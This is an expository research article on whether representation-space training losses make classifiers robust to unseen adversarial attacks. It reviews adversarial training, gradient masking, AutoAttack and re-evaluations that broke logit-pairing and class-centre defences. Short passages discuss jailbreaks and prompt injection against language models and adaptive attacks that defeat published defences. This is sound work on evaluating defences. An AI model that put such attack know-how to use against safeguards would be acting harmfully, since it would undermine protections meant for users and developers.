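# Do representation-space training objectives make models robust to unseen adversarial attacks?

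## What the question asks and how it can be tested

A machine-learning model is adversarially robust if it keeps giving correct outputs when someone deliberately alters its inputs. Neural networks are not robust by default. An attacker can make an image classifier mislabel a photograph with pixel changes too small for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example. To attack a language model, someone rewrites a prompt until the model gives an answer that its developers trained it to refuse.

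The usual defence against adversarial attacks is to train the model on attacked inputs and penalise wrong outputs. Some researchers add a representation-space objective, which is a penalty computed from the model's internal activations. For instance, the penalty may draw the activations of an attacked image towards those of clean images of the same class. Researchers who propose such objectives often report protection against attacks absent from training. That claim is hard to judge because "unseen" has several meanings and because a defence can look strong when the attack used to test it is weak.

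### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

Robustness is always relative to a threat model, the set of changes an attacker may make. For images, this is usually a limit on the size of the perturbation, $\|x'-x\|_p \le \epsilon$, where $x$ is the original image and $x'$ is the altered one. The $\ell_\infty$ norm measures the largest change to any single pixel value, and the $\ell_2$ norm measures the Euclidean length of the whole change. A common setting on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, is $\ell_\infty$ with $\epsilon = 8/255$, which lets every pixel value change by up to 8 on a 0–255 scale. Most researchers assume a white-box attacker, who knows the model's architecture and weights.

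Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Researchers cannot check every allowed perturbation of the inputs to a large network, so they run an attack and count the inputs on which it fails. The result is an upper bound on the model's accuracy against all allowed perturbations, because a better attack may find errors that the first one missed.

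The standard defence is adversarial training, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote as a min-max problem. Over $n$ training examples it reads

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{x_i' \in x_i+\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x_i', y_i).$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ is its label, $x_i'$ is the attacked version of that input, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed perturbations. The loss $L$ is normally cross-entropy, which grows as the probability of the correct label falls. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the weights to reduce the loss under that perturbation.

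Mądry and colleagues approximate the inner step with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\right).$$

Each step computes how the loss changes with each pixel, moves every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and then uses the operator $\Pi$ to project the result back into the allowed set. Training uses the attacked images to update the weights. The attack must then run again on the next batch because the model has changed.

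### Training on representations

A representation is the vector of activations $h(x)$ that a network computes at some layer for an input $x$. If $g$ stands for the remaining layers, the output is $g(h(x))$. Cross-entropy constrains only this output. Two images can receive the same label even when their representations are far apart, and an attacked image can keep its correct label by only a small margin.

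The case for training on representations runs as follows. If the attacked image stays close to the clean one at layer $h$, the later layers receive nearly the same vector and should compute nearly the same answer, however the attacker made the change. When $g$ stretches distances by at most a factor $K$,

$$\|g(h(x'))-g(h(x))\| \le K\,\|h(x')-h(x)\|.$$

The weak point of the argument is the distance on the right-hand side of the inequality. Training makes this distance small for the perturbations that the training attack finds. The inequality does not guarantee that it will also be small for other kinds of perturbations, so this has to be tested experimentally.

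The triplet loss is a common way to shape these distances. It takes an anchor $x_a$, a positive $x_p$ that should lie near it and a negative $x_n$ that should lie farther off:

$$L_{\text{trip}} = \max\big(0,\; d(h(x_a),h(x_p)) - d(h(x_a),h(x_n)) + m\big)$$

with $d$ a distance and $m>0$ a margin. The loss reaches zero once the negative is at least $m$ farther from the anchor than the positive. For robustness, the anchor can be an attacked image, the positive a clean image of the same true class and the negative an image of another class. The total loss is then cross-entropy plus a weighted triplet term. One quirk matters later: if the negative already lies farther away than the positive, and nothing fixes the length of the vectors, training can satisfy the margin by enlarging all representations without rearranging them.

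Representation-space loss terms serve different purposes, and evidence for one purpose does not carry over to another. Some terms pull an attacked input $x'$ towards its clean original $x$ by minimising $d(h(x'),h(x))$. This needs no labels and does not constrain where other classes lie. A network could satisfy it by mapping every input to the same vector, so the classification loss has to prevent that. Other terms push an attacked input away from other classes, which widens the gap that an attacker must cross. The choice of negatives matters a great deal for these terms, because a negative beyond the margin contributes no gradient. The triplet loss does both, though its positive may be another image of the same class instead of the clean original.

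In language models, the aim is usually to separate harmful from harmless content. The training term moves the representations of harmful requests or answers away from their original positions and keeps the harmless ones in place. Any prompt that obtains a harmful answer counts as a successful attack, and the attacker has no class boundary to cross with a small change. This kind of training may involve no search for attacks, in which case every attack is literally unseen and the label "unseen" is much less informative.

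### What "unseen" can mean

In the mildest sense, an unseen attack is a new algorithm within the same threat model. The defender trains with PGD, and the tester searches the same set of perturbations with a different algorithm. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that a model robust to PGD would be robust to every attack that relies only on gradients. This has held up fairly well for their own CIFAR-10 model. Its reported robust accuracy was 47.0%, and the much more varied set of attacks in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) lowered it to 44.0%.

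A larger perturbation of the same kind is a harder test. A large enough change turns one image into another, so robust accuracy must eventually reach zero, and the useful measurement is how fast it falls as the perturbation grows. A new norm changes the shape of the set of allowed perturbations. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) notes, citing earlier work, that training only on $\ell_\infty$ examples gives limited robustness under other distance measures.

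Attacks that differ more from those used in training can make changes that no small norm describes, such as blur, rotation, warping or fog. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a test from six attacks, mostly of this type: $\ell_1$ perturbations, elastic warping, changes to JPEG coefficients, fog, snow and a textured noise called Gabor noise. A score of 100 on an attack means that a model is as accurate as models trained against that attack. On a 100-class subset of the ImageNet photographs, an undefended model averaged 14.0 over the six. Training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks raised the average to 42.3 at a moderate perturbation size. At the largest size, the average fell to 31.8, although the score against $\ell_\infty$ attacks rose from 72.1 to 88.1. Adversarial training therefore gives some robustness to unseen attacks, but past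 some point, more robustness inside the training threat model comes with less outside it. A representation-space objective has to beat adversarial training on unseen attacks, not just an undefended model.

The effect of blur and weather changes also depends on whether someone optimises them to fool the classifier. Kang and colleagues found that random fog or snow has little effect on a classifier, while optimised versions cause confident errors. A test on random corruptions measures average behaviour without an attacker.

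For language models, the analogous unseen attack is a prompt in a new style or language, such as a role-play, a nonsense suffix, a conversation spread over many turns, or a translation. Researchers have no accepted norm for measuring the distance between prompts, so they cannot quantify how new a style is.

Researchers disagree about whether it is fair to test a defence outside its training threat model. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, hold that an attack outside the stated threat model teaches something useful but does not break the defence, whose authors never claimed it would resist that attack. Kang and colleagues answer, in effect, that real attackers do not keep to the stated set. The dispute matters much less when a defence's authors claim protection against unseen attacks, since they have then widened their own threat model. However,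 they often don't say where the widened set ends, and Carlini and colleagues warn that a claim without a threat model tends to be either unfalsifiable or trivially false.

### Why an unseen attack is not an adaptive one

An attack is unseen if the model was not trained on it, and adaptive if someone designed it to defeat a particular defence, using knowledge of that defence. The two properties are independent. For example, PGD with a new loss function may be adaptive against a model trained on PGD, while a fixed set of rotated images may be new to the model and still weak.

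Weak unseen attacks easily produce misleading results. Kang and colleagues used elastic warping to test a model trained against $\ell_2$ attacks. The model's robustness appeared to transfer at small distortions but not at larger ones. Default attack settings give similarly misleading results because researchers tuned them on older defences. For these reasons, Carlini and colleagues consider an evaluation against non-adaptive attacks to be "of very limited utility".

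An attacker with ten methods will use whichever one works on a given input, so an input should count as safe only if every attack fails on it. The model's accuracy against each attack, or the mean of those accuracies, can be much higher than the share of inputs that are safe by this standard.

### Gradient masking

PGD depends on a gradient that points towards higher loss. Gradient masking occurs when a defence disrupts this gradient without removing the adversarial examples. PGD then fails to find them, so the model looks robust. Athalye and colleagues traced the effect to operations without useful derivatives, randomness at test time, and very deep computations in which gradients vanish or explode. They examined nine defences presented at one 2018 conference with claims of white-box robustness. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks within the original threat models defeated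 six of those completely and one partly.

A representation-space term is usually smooth, so crude forms of gradient masking are unlikely, and saturation is the more likely problem. When a network assigns a probability close to 1 to the correct label, the gradient of cross-entropy shrinks towards zero, and in finite arithmetic it can become exactly zero. Multiplying all the class scores (logits) by a constant can cause this without changing any of the network's decisions. Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 model that kept 79.7% accuracy against a PGD variant using cross-entropy, but only 41.2% against the same variant using a loss unaffected by the scale of the logits. An objective that rewards large distances between classes could unintentionally push a network towards saturation. Training settings alone may also cause masking. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, cites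 work by Li and colleagues that found masking in TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, at certain batch sizes, loss weights and learning rates.

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs, with the caution that they may not catch every case:

- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack, which has no access to the weights, does better than a white-box attack.
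- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails to reach 100% success.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient-based attack finds none.
- A larger perturbation limit does not increase the attack's success.

### AutoAttack and adaptive evaluation

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that nobody would have to tune an attack for each new model. It combines four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step size: they start with large steps, halve them when progress stops and resume from the best point so far. One of the two maximises cross-entropy. The other maximises the difference of logits ratio,

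$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{j\neq y} z_j \; - \; z_y}{s_1 - s_3},$$

where $z_j$ is the score of class $j$, $y$ is the correct class, and $s_1$ and $s_3$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Because a common factor cancels, inflated scores cannot flatten this loss. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of it, aiming at nine wrong classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The last, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients at all, which makes it a direct check on masking. An input counts as robust only if all four fail.

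Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, their ensemble of attacks, on 49 deterministic models from published defences. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one model, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. They still call AutoAttack a minimal test and not the ultimate attack.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defences they chose from leading conferences, although nearly all of the original papers included an adaptive evaluation. AutoAttack had covered four of the thirteen, and on two of those it succeeded only partly, while the hand-designed attacks succeeded completely. Their central recommendation is that a person must design the attack for the specific defence being tested. Results against older attacks, including adaptive attacks on earlier defences,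 serve only as a sanity check, because for any given attack someone can build a fragile defence that happens to stop it.

Tramèr and colleagues also advise that such an attack should be simple, as close as possible to plain gradient descent on the whole defence, so that failures are easy to diagnose. Its loss should be consistent, meaning that a higher loss always brings the attacker nearer to success. One defence they studied classified images by comparing the scores of separate detectors, one per class. The original evaluation attacked it by raising the highest score among the wrong classes, but that loss can grow while all the scores rise together and the prediction stays the same. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each wrong class in turn and penalised high scores for the other classes, which reduced robust accuracy from 55% to 37%.

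### Evaluation practice in 2026

Image classifiers have a common standard in *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard that runs AutoAttack on each defence independently of its authors. It flags results that may be unreliable and records any lower accuracy that an outside attack obtains. It excludes some types of defence, such as randomised models, for which no standard attack is dependable. AutoAttack on RobustBench remains the reference in 2026, but its limits are clearer. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) criticises the reliance on a single perturbation size. When the size was varied under the $\ell_2$ norm on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking. The paper proposes reporting the whole curve of accuracy against perturbation size, using ensembles of attacks that search for the smallest successful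 change. Its $\ell_2$ ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 held-out defences.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that adversarial robustness has become harder to define, achieve and evaluate with language models. An attacker can write any text, and because text is discrete, gradients are a poor guide in the search for attacks. Skilled people still find attacks that automated methods miss. An embedding attack avoids the problem of discreteness by optimising the model's input vectors directly instead of choosing words, but it requires access that users of a hosted model lack. Scoring is also uncertain. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that obtain a harmful answer, usually as judged by another language model. Many of these judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a success, even if the answer is harmless.

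*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that most defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads) are also no longer tested against strong adaptive attacks, and describes attacks that broke twelve well-known defences fully or substantially. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) shows how much testing with only fixed attacks can understate how vulnerable a defence is. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the strongest adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gap was smaller, at 11.5 percentage points.

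### Four tests for a claimed defence

Most representation-space methods include adversarial training, which improves robustness by itself. Testing the effect of the representation-space objective therefore requires a baseline model that has the same architecture, data and training attack and differs only in lacking the extra term. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone.

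The test also needs strong attacks, with AutoAttack as the minimum for images, and an attack on the representation term itself. A natural choice for the second is what Tramèr and colleagues call a feature adversary, which perturbs the input until its representation at an inner layer matches that of an ordinary image from another class. This directly targets the distances that the training term was supposed to control.

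The unseen attacks should include new algorithms, new norms and new types of distortion, because a model that resists a new algorithm may still fail against a new norm or type of distortion. The tester should optimise each attack against the defended model over a range of perturbation sizes.

Someone other than a defence's authors should also evaluate it. Croce and Hein found that self-reported robust accuracy is often too high, even when authors tried to follow published guidelines. If no outside group has attacked a defence, its reported robust accuracy is an upper bound that only its authors have tried to lower.

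## Logit pairing and class-centre losses: gains that stronger attacks reduced or removed

Adversarial logit pairing and class-centre losses are two early kinds of representation-space objective for image classifiers, proposed before AutoAttack became a standard test of robustness. Adversarial logit pairing trains a model to give an attacked image class scores close to those of the clean original. Class-centre losses gather the representations of each class into a tight cluster far from the other clusters. Papers on both kinds reported large gains in robustness, but most of these gains shrank or disappeared when other researchers attacked the models again.

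The later attacks were "unseen" only in a weak sense. They used the norm and, to within rounding, the perturbation size that the defenders had chosen, but changed the number of steps, the number of random starting points, or the loss that the attack maximised.

### Adversarial logit pairing

A classifier's logits $z(x)$, its class scores for an image $x$, are the last vector before the output, so a penalty on the distance between two logit vectors is a borderline case of a representation-space objective. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added such a penalty to adversarial training:

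$$J(\theta) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} D\big(z(x_i),\, z(x_i')\big).$$

Here $J$ is the cross-entropy on a batch of $m$ clean images and their attacked copies, $x_i'$ is the attacked copy of $x_i$, $D$ is an $\ell_2$ loss, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pairing.

Adversarial training already trains the network to give $x_i$ and $x_i'$ the same label. But the cross-entropy loss doesn't indicate that an attacked picture of a cat is more similar to the original picture than to pictures of other cats. Kannan and colleagues hoped that pairing would supply this information and so make the logits depend on meaningful features, such as the position of the cat's ears. They suggested matching intermediate features instead of logits as a next step.

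The main claim concerned accuracy on ImageNet under targeted attacks, which try to induce one particular wrong class, with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of $\epsilon = 16/255$. The paired model kept 27.9% accuracy, compared with 3.9% for the same architecture with adversarial training but no pairing. (The abstract gives the improvement as "from 1.5% to 27.9%", but the 1.5% belongs to a model from earlier work by Kurakin, Goodfellow and a third co-author, so 3.9% is the fair baseline.) The gains were modest on smaller datasets, from 93.2% to 96.4% on MNIST (handwritten digits) and from 44.4% to 46.9% on SVHN (photographed house numbers).

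Kannan and colleagues reported the worst result across eight attacks. The attacks differed in how they chose the target class, whether they started at a random point and whether they took one step or several, but none took more than ten steps.

Adversarial Logit Pairing also proposed two methods that use no attacked images and need much less compute than adversarial training. Clean logit pairing trains the model to give similar logits to two randomly chosen clean images, which usually belong to different classes. Logit squeezing penalises the norm of the logit vector. With Gaussian noise added to the training images, logit squeezing kept 86.4% accuracy against PGD on MNIST, not far below adversarial training. Since these models never saw an attack in training, the result seemed to show protection against unseen attacks.

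### Re-evaluation with more steps and restarts

Within months, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked an ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released. They first raised the number of PGD steps in the released evaluation code from 20 to 100, which already lowered accuracy considerably. They then ran their own standard PGD for up to 1,000 steps. At $\epsilon = 16/255$, the model's accuracy was 0.6% under targeted attack, which produced the target class in 98.6% of cases, and 0.1% under untargeted attack, where any wrong class will do.

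Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but replied that their published figures came from other models, which they had not released, so the 27.9% and the 0.6% describe different networks. The released model was also trained with a weaker method than the one they had mainly recommended, which added logit pairing to adversarial training. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* that the released model's cross-entropy term used only clean images, and that attacked images entered training only through the pairing term.

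Mosbach and colleagues tested both methods, training most of the models themselves. They searched over attack step sizes and step counts, then ran the strongest setting from many random starting points, counting an image as robust only if every run failed. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, both at $\epsilon = 16/255$. The short attack has 10 steps and one start, and the long attack has 400 larger steps and 100 starts. The attacks are untargeted on CIFAR-10 and targeted at a random wrong class on Tiny ImageNet.

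| Training | CIFAR-10, short | CIFAR-10, long | Tiny ImageNet, short | Tiny ImageNet, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| Clean logit pairing | 2.8% | 0.0% | 12.2% | 0.7% |
| Logit squeezing | 27.0% | 1.7% | 12.8% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial pairing, cross-entropy on clean images | 23.6% | 10.7% | 17.2% | 0.8% |
| Half attacked images | 18.6% | 7.3% | 25.1% | 9.4% |
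| Half attacked images, with pairing | 21.8% | 10.5% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| All attacked images | 16.0% | 6.7% | 25.5% | 16.3% |
| All attacked images, with pairing | 19.0% | 6.4% | 25.4% | 16.5% |

Stronger attacks removed most of the apparent robustness of logit squeezing and clean logit pairing. This took more effort on MNIST, where an attack with 200 steps from 10,000 starting points reduced accuracy under attack from 70.6% to 5.0% for logit squeezing and from 62.4% to 4.1% for clean logit pairing. The accuracy of a Tiny ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released fell from 31.8% to 3.6%.

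Adversarial pairing added 3 to 4 percentage points when half of the training images were attacked. When all of them were attacked, the difference was 0.3 points or less in either direction. That is noise, because Mosbach and colleagues used 1,000 test images, which gives a sampling error of about one point at these accuracies. Pairing may give extra weight to attacked images, which would partly make up for having fewer of them.

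When training used untargeted attacks, logit pairing raised robust accuracy on Tiny ImageNet from 17.9% to 20.1% but cut clean accuracy from 54.7% to 37.4%. Mosbach and colleagues left open whether the remaining gains were real robustness or a distortion that an even longer attack would overcome.

### How the loss surface misled short attacks

In an ordinary network, PGD follows the gradient steadily to higher loss and needs only a few steps. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss of the logit-paired model over a small plane of perturbed images, with the sign of the gradient as one axis and a random direction as the other. In some plots, the loss surface was bumpier than in an undefended network, and the loss was lower close to the original image. An attack on the paired model needed more steps to converge, but at $\epsilon = 16/255$ the accuracy of both networks fell to near zero.

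A bumpy loss surface has many local maxima, and a PGD run stops when it reaches one, so the result depends on where the run started. Mosbach and colleagues showed this by running PGD from 10,000 starting points on individual MNIST images and plotting the final losses. When the loss is above $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.3$, which they marked on the plots, the correct class has a probability below 0.1. With ten classes, some wrong class must then have a higher probability, so the attack has succeeded. For some images, most runs stopped below this threshold, and only runs from a favourable start exceeded it.

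The training procedure makes this outcome easy to reach, because both the cross-entropy on $x_i'$ and the pairing term depend on the attacked copy that a short attack finds. Training can lower both terms either by removing the adversarial examples around $x_i$ or by reshaping the loss surface so that the short attack stops at a harmless point, where the logits have barely moved. Both solutions can give the same training loss. Tramèr and colleagues describe the same failure in later defences that build on adversarial training, where the model will not resist a stronger attack if the training attack does not reliably find adversarial examples.

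Plots of the loss surface are only a rough guide. On MNIST, Mosbach and colleagues found a local maximum right at the input for the model trained with adversarial pairing and clean cross-entropy. This should hinder PGD, but the model still kept 88.9% accuracy when PGD was given 10,000 starts. Gradient-free search was also inconclusive. One run of SPSA, an attack that estimates the slope from the model's scores at random nearby points, reduced logit squeezing to 54.1% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 70.6% under default PGD. A gradient-free attack doing better than PGD is one of the warning signs of gradient masking, but SPSA still left accuracy far above the 5.0% reached by a more extensive PGD attack.

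### Prototype conformity loss

Pairing says nothing about where the other classes lie. Class-centre losses start from that question. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, argued that small perturbations succeed because representations of different classes lie close together. Their prototype conformity loss gives each of the $k$ classes a centre $w_j$, which the network learns along with its weights. For images with representations $f_i$ and classes $y_i$ it is

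$$\mathcal{L}_{PC} = \sum_i \Big\{ \|f_i - w_{y_i}\|_2 - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq y_i}\big(\|f_i - w_j\|_2 + \|w_{y_i} - w_j\|_2\big)\Big\}.$$

The first distance draws an image towards the centre of its own class. The inner sum pushes it away from the other centres and pushes the centres apart. Mustafa and colleagues added this loss to the cross-entropy and applied it at three depths of a 110-layer network.

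The formula has no margin beyond which further separation stops lowering the loss. Every term is a distance, so doubling all representations and centres doubles the bracket. Once the bracket is negative, training can lower the loss just by scaling them up. The triplet loss has the same weakness, but there the gain has an upper limit.

Mustafa and colleagues tested their prototype loss on CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 0.03$, almost the same as 8/255. Against PGD, a network trained with ordinary cross-entropy kept 0.01% accuracy. Adding the prototype loss, without training on attacked images, raised this to 27.2%. Combining the prototype loss with adversarial training gave 42.5% when the training attack was FGSM, which takes a single gradient step, and 46.7% when it was PGD, with a clean accuracy of 91.9% in the PGD case. Their main results do not include the same network trained with PGD but without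 the prototype loss, so it is unknown how much of the 46.7% came from the prototype loss.

The prototype-loss paper reports checks for three of the symptoms of gradient masking listed by Athalye and colleagues, and none appeared. Iterative attacks beat single-step ones, white-box attacks beat black-box ones, and accuracy fell to zero as the perturbation grew. The paper also reports an adaptive attack that maximised the prototype loss together with the cross-entropy. Accuracy barely changed, at 27.1% without adversarial training and 44.8% with PGD training.

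The attack was too short. All the PGD runs used ten steps of size $\epsilon/10$, so no pixel could move more than $\epsilon$ in total. Each pixel's allowed range is $2\epsilon$ wide, so a run that started near one edge could not reach the other.

### The Max-Mahalanobis center loss

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, took the idea of class centres further and removed cross-entropy from training altogether. Their Max-Mahalanobis center loss is

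$$\mathcal{L}_{MMC}(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|h(x) - \mu_y^*\|_2^2,$$

where $h(x)$ is the representation and $\mu_y^*$ is the centre of class $y$. The centres are fixed before training. They all have the same length, 10 in the main experiments, and point in directions that make the smallest angle between any two of them as large as possible. Fixed centres stop the network from enlarging its representations for reward, and they also stop it from collapsing every class onto one point.

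Pang and colleagues designed their loss in response to a statistical result that robust learning needs more data than ordinary learning. They could not add images, so they tried to pack the existing ones more densely in representation space. They showed that cross-entropy lets representations spread out thinly as the loss falls, while under their loss the density around a class centre rises steeply. Each image then has many neighbours of its own class, which they expected to improve robustness. But this density describes only clean training images, so it does not show where the representation of an attacked image will land.

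The model trained only on clean images kept 24.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 8/255$ under a 50-step untargeted attack adapted to the new loss. Ordinary cross-entropy gave 3.6% under standard PGD. Choosing the centres at random gave 18.4%, so the arrangement of the centres seemed to matter as well as the compactness of the clusters.

The results differed with adversarial training, for which Pang and colleagues did provide matched baselines. The new loss raised accuracy from 47.8% to 53.5% when the training attack was targeted, and from 53.9% to 55.0% when it was untargeted.

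Pang and colleagues claimed larger gains against attacks that differed from the one used in training. At 16/255, twice the perturbation limit used in training, their model trained on targeted attacks kept 45.1% accuracy, while its cross-entropy counterpart kept 16.0%. For the pair trained on untargeted attacks, the figures were 27.7% and 21.5%. The first comparison should have raised suspicion, because doubling the limit lowered the defended model's accuracy by only 8 points, compared with 32 for the baseline. A drop that small often means that the attack isn't making full use of the larger limit.

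The tests on other kinds of change were milder, since they used random changes that were not optimised to fool the model. Among models trained on clean images, the new loss raised accuracy from 52.0% to 69.3% under random Gaussian noise and from 83.5% to 87.2% under random rotation.

### AutoAttack and adaptive results

Croce and Hein included both losses when they ran AutoAttack on published defences. The table below shows their results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. For comparison, it includes the model of Mądry and colleagues, which uses only adversarial training. The "Reported" column gives the robust accuracy from each original paper. The next four columns give the accuracy under each component of AutoAttack alone, and the last gives the share of images on which all four failed.

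| Model | Clean | Reported | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, logit ratio | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype conformity | 89.16% | 32.32% | 8.16% | 1.13% | 0.71% | 33.91% | 0.28% |
| Max-Mahalanobis, clean training | 93.52% | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Max-Mahalanobis, adversarial training | 80.89% | 55.0% | 57.07% | 43.50% | 44.06% | 49.73% | 43.48% |
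| Adversarial training alone | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |

Stronger attacks cut the prototype model's robust accuracy from the reported 32.32% to 0.28%. A plain cross-entropy attack with 100 steps and an automatic step size was enough to reduce it to 8.16%, so most of the overestimate came from the short original attack rather than from unusual masking. The result shows that a defence can pass the usual checks for masking and still have almost no robustness. It is unclear whether the tested model was the version with adversarial training or the one without, because its clean accuracy of 89.16% and the reported 32.32% match no CIFAR-10 result in the tables of Mustafa and colleagues.

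The Max-Mahalanobis model with clean training failed in another way. PGD with cross-entropy left its accuracy at 89.48%, while PGD with the logit ratio fooled it on every image. Softmax saturation would explain the difference. Ten centres of length 10, spread as widely as possible, have an inner product of $-100/9 \approx -11$ with one another. If the score of a class is the inner product of the representation with that class's centre, a representation at its own centre scores 100 for the correct class and $-11$ for every other. The gap of 111 gives each wrong class a probability near $e^{-111}$, or about $10^{-48}$, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of cross-entropy then becomes zero too, but the gradient of the logit ratio does not.

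Pang and colleagues attacked the distance to the class centres because they knew that cross-entropy was poorly suited to attacking these models. Their untargeted attack maximised the distance from the correct centre. This loss is also flawed, because a representation can move straight outwards past its own centre, which increases the distance without bringing it closer to any other class. Their targeted attack avoids this problem by minimising the distance to a chosen wrong centre, but that goal is stricter than necessary, because an attack only has to move the representation across the boundary between two classes, not all the way to the second class's centre.

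Tramèr and colleagues also circumvented this loss, one of thirteen defences for which they designed attacks by hand. Their attack used a better-chosen objective and different methods to optimise it. Both fit the AutoAttack results, in which the same model appears almost fully robust or not robust at all, depending on the loss the attack uses.

With adversarial training, the Max-Mahalanobis model kept 43.48%, which is real robustness as far as AutoAttack can measure it, but slightly below the 44.04% of the older model that used adversarial training alone. Because the two networks differ in architecture and training details, this comparison can't show whether the loss helped or hurt slightly. The 43.48% result does not support the 55.0% figure. The component columns also show that some distortion remained after adversarial training. Cross-entropy PGD overestimated this model's accuracy by nearly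 14 points, against less than one point for the model of Mądry and colleagues, and the gradient-free Square Attack lowered its accuracy further than cross-entropy PGD did.

### Why wide separation need not stop an attack

The argument for class-centre losses is geometric, and part of it is sound. Suppose that a classifier picks the nearest centre, that any two centres are at least $D$ apart, and that the clean image $x$ lies within $r$ of its own centre. Write

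$$\rho(x) = \max_{x' \in x+\mathcal{S}} \|h(x') - h(x)\|$$

for the farthest that any allowed perturbation can move its representation. If $r + \rho(x) < D/2$, the attacked image remains nearer to its own centre than to any other, and no attack succeeds. Mustafa and colleagues state a guarantee of the same kind, in which the margin between classes must exceed twice the reach of the attack.

Training on clean images makes $r$ small and $D$ large but does nothing to limit $\rho$, the reach of the attack. The guarantee treats $\rho$ as fixed, whereas in a real network it depends on the same weights that training is changing. For example, multiplying every representation by ten makes both $D$ and $\rho$ ten times larger.

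A one-dimensional example shows that a network can cluster clean inputs perfectly and still be vulnerable to attack. Let all inputs of class A sit at $-1$ and all inputs of class B at $+1$, and let the attacker move an input by at most 0.1. One network outputs $-M$ for every input below $-0.95$ and $+M$ for every input above it. It maps each class's clean inputs to a single point, and the two points are $2M$ apart. But if an attacker moves a class A input from $-1$ to $-0.9$, the network outputs $+M$, the same as for class B, however large $M$ is. A second network switches at 0 instead, so no allowed attack changes its output. The two networks represent all clean inputs identically, so any loss computed only from those representations has the same value for both.

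Separating classes can even make a network less robust. If two images of different classes lie a distance $s$ apart as inputs and $D$ apart as representations, then somewhere on the line between them the network must stretch distances by a factor of at least $D/s$, which grows with $D$. Robustness depends on whether this stretching happens in the empty space between the classes or right beside an image, and training on clean images doesn't determine which.

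Research on neural collapse supports this argument with real networks. In neural collapse, which classifiers approach late in ordinary training, the representations of each class contract towards their mean, and the means spread out into a symmetric arrangement with equal angles. Pang and colleagues fixed their centres in this same arrangement in advance. Ordinary training thus tends towards tight, evenly separated clusters without any special loss, yet ordinary networks have almost no robustness to PGD.

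Robust networks also do not need neural collapse. *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023) reports that standard adversarial training produces strong collapse on both clean and perturbed images, while TRADES, a variant of it, produces none. In Croce and Hein's tests, the published TRADES model kept 53.1% accuracy under AutoAttack at $\epsilon = 0.031$, against 44.0% at 8/255 for the standard adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues. These may not be the networks whose geometry the 2023 paper measured, but the comparison gives no reason to think that collapse makes a network robust.

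The same paper also reports that nearest-neighbour classifiers built on a network's representations can be remarkably accurate and robust, even when the network had only ordinary training. In such networks this robustness is present in the early layers but fades quickly in the later ones, whereas in adversarially trained networks it does not fade in the same way. Mustafa and colleagues had found their loss most effective in the deepest layers, but they measured its effect with the ten-step attack, and tight clusters in those layers help little if earlier layers have already amplified the perturbation.

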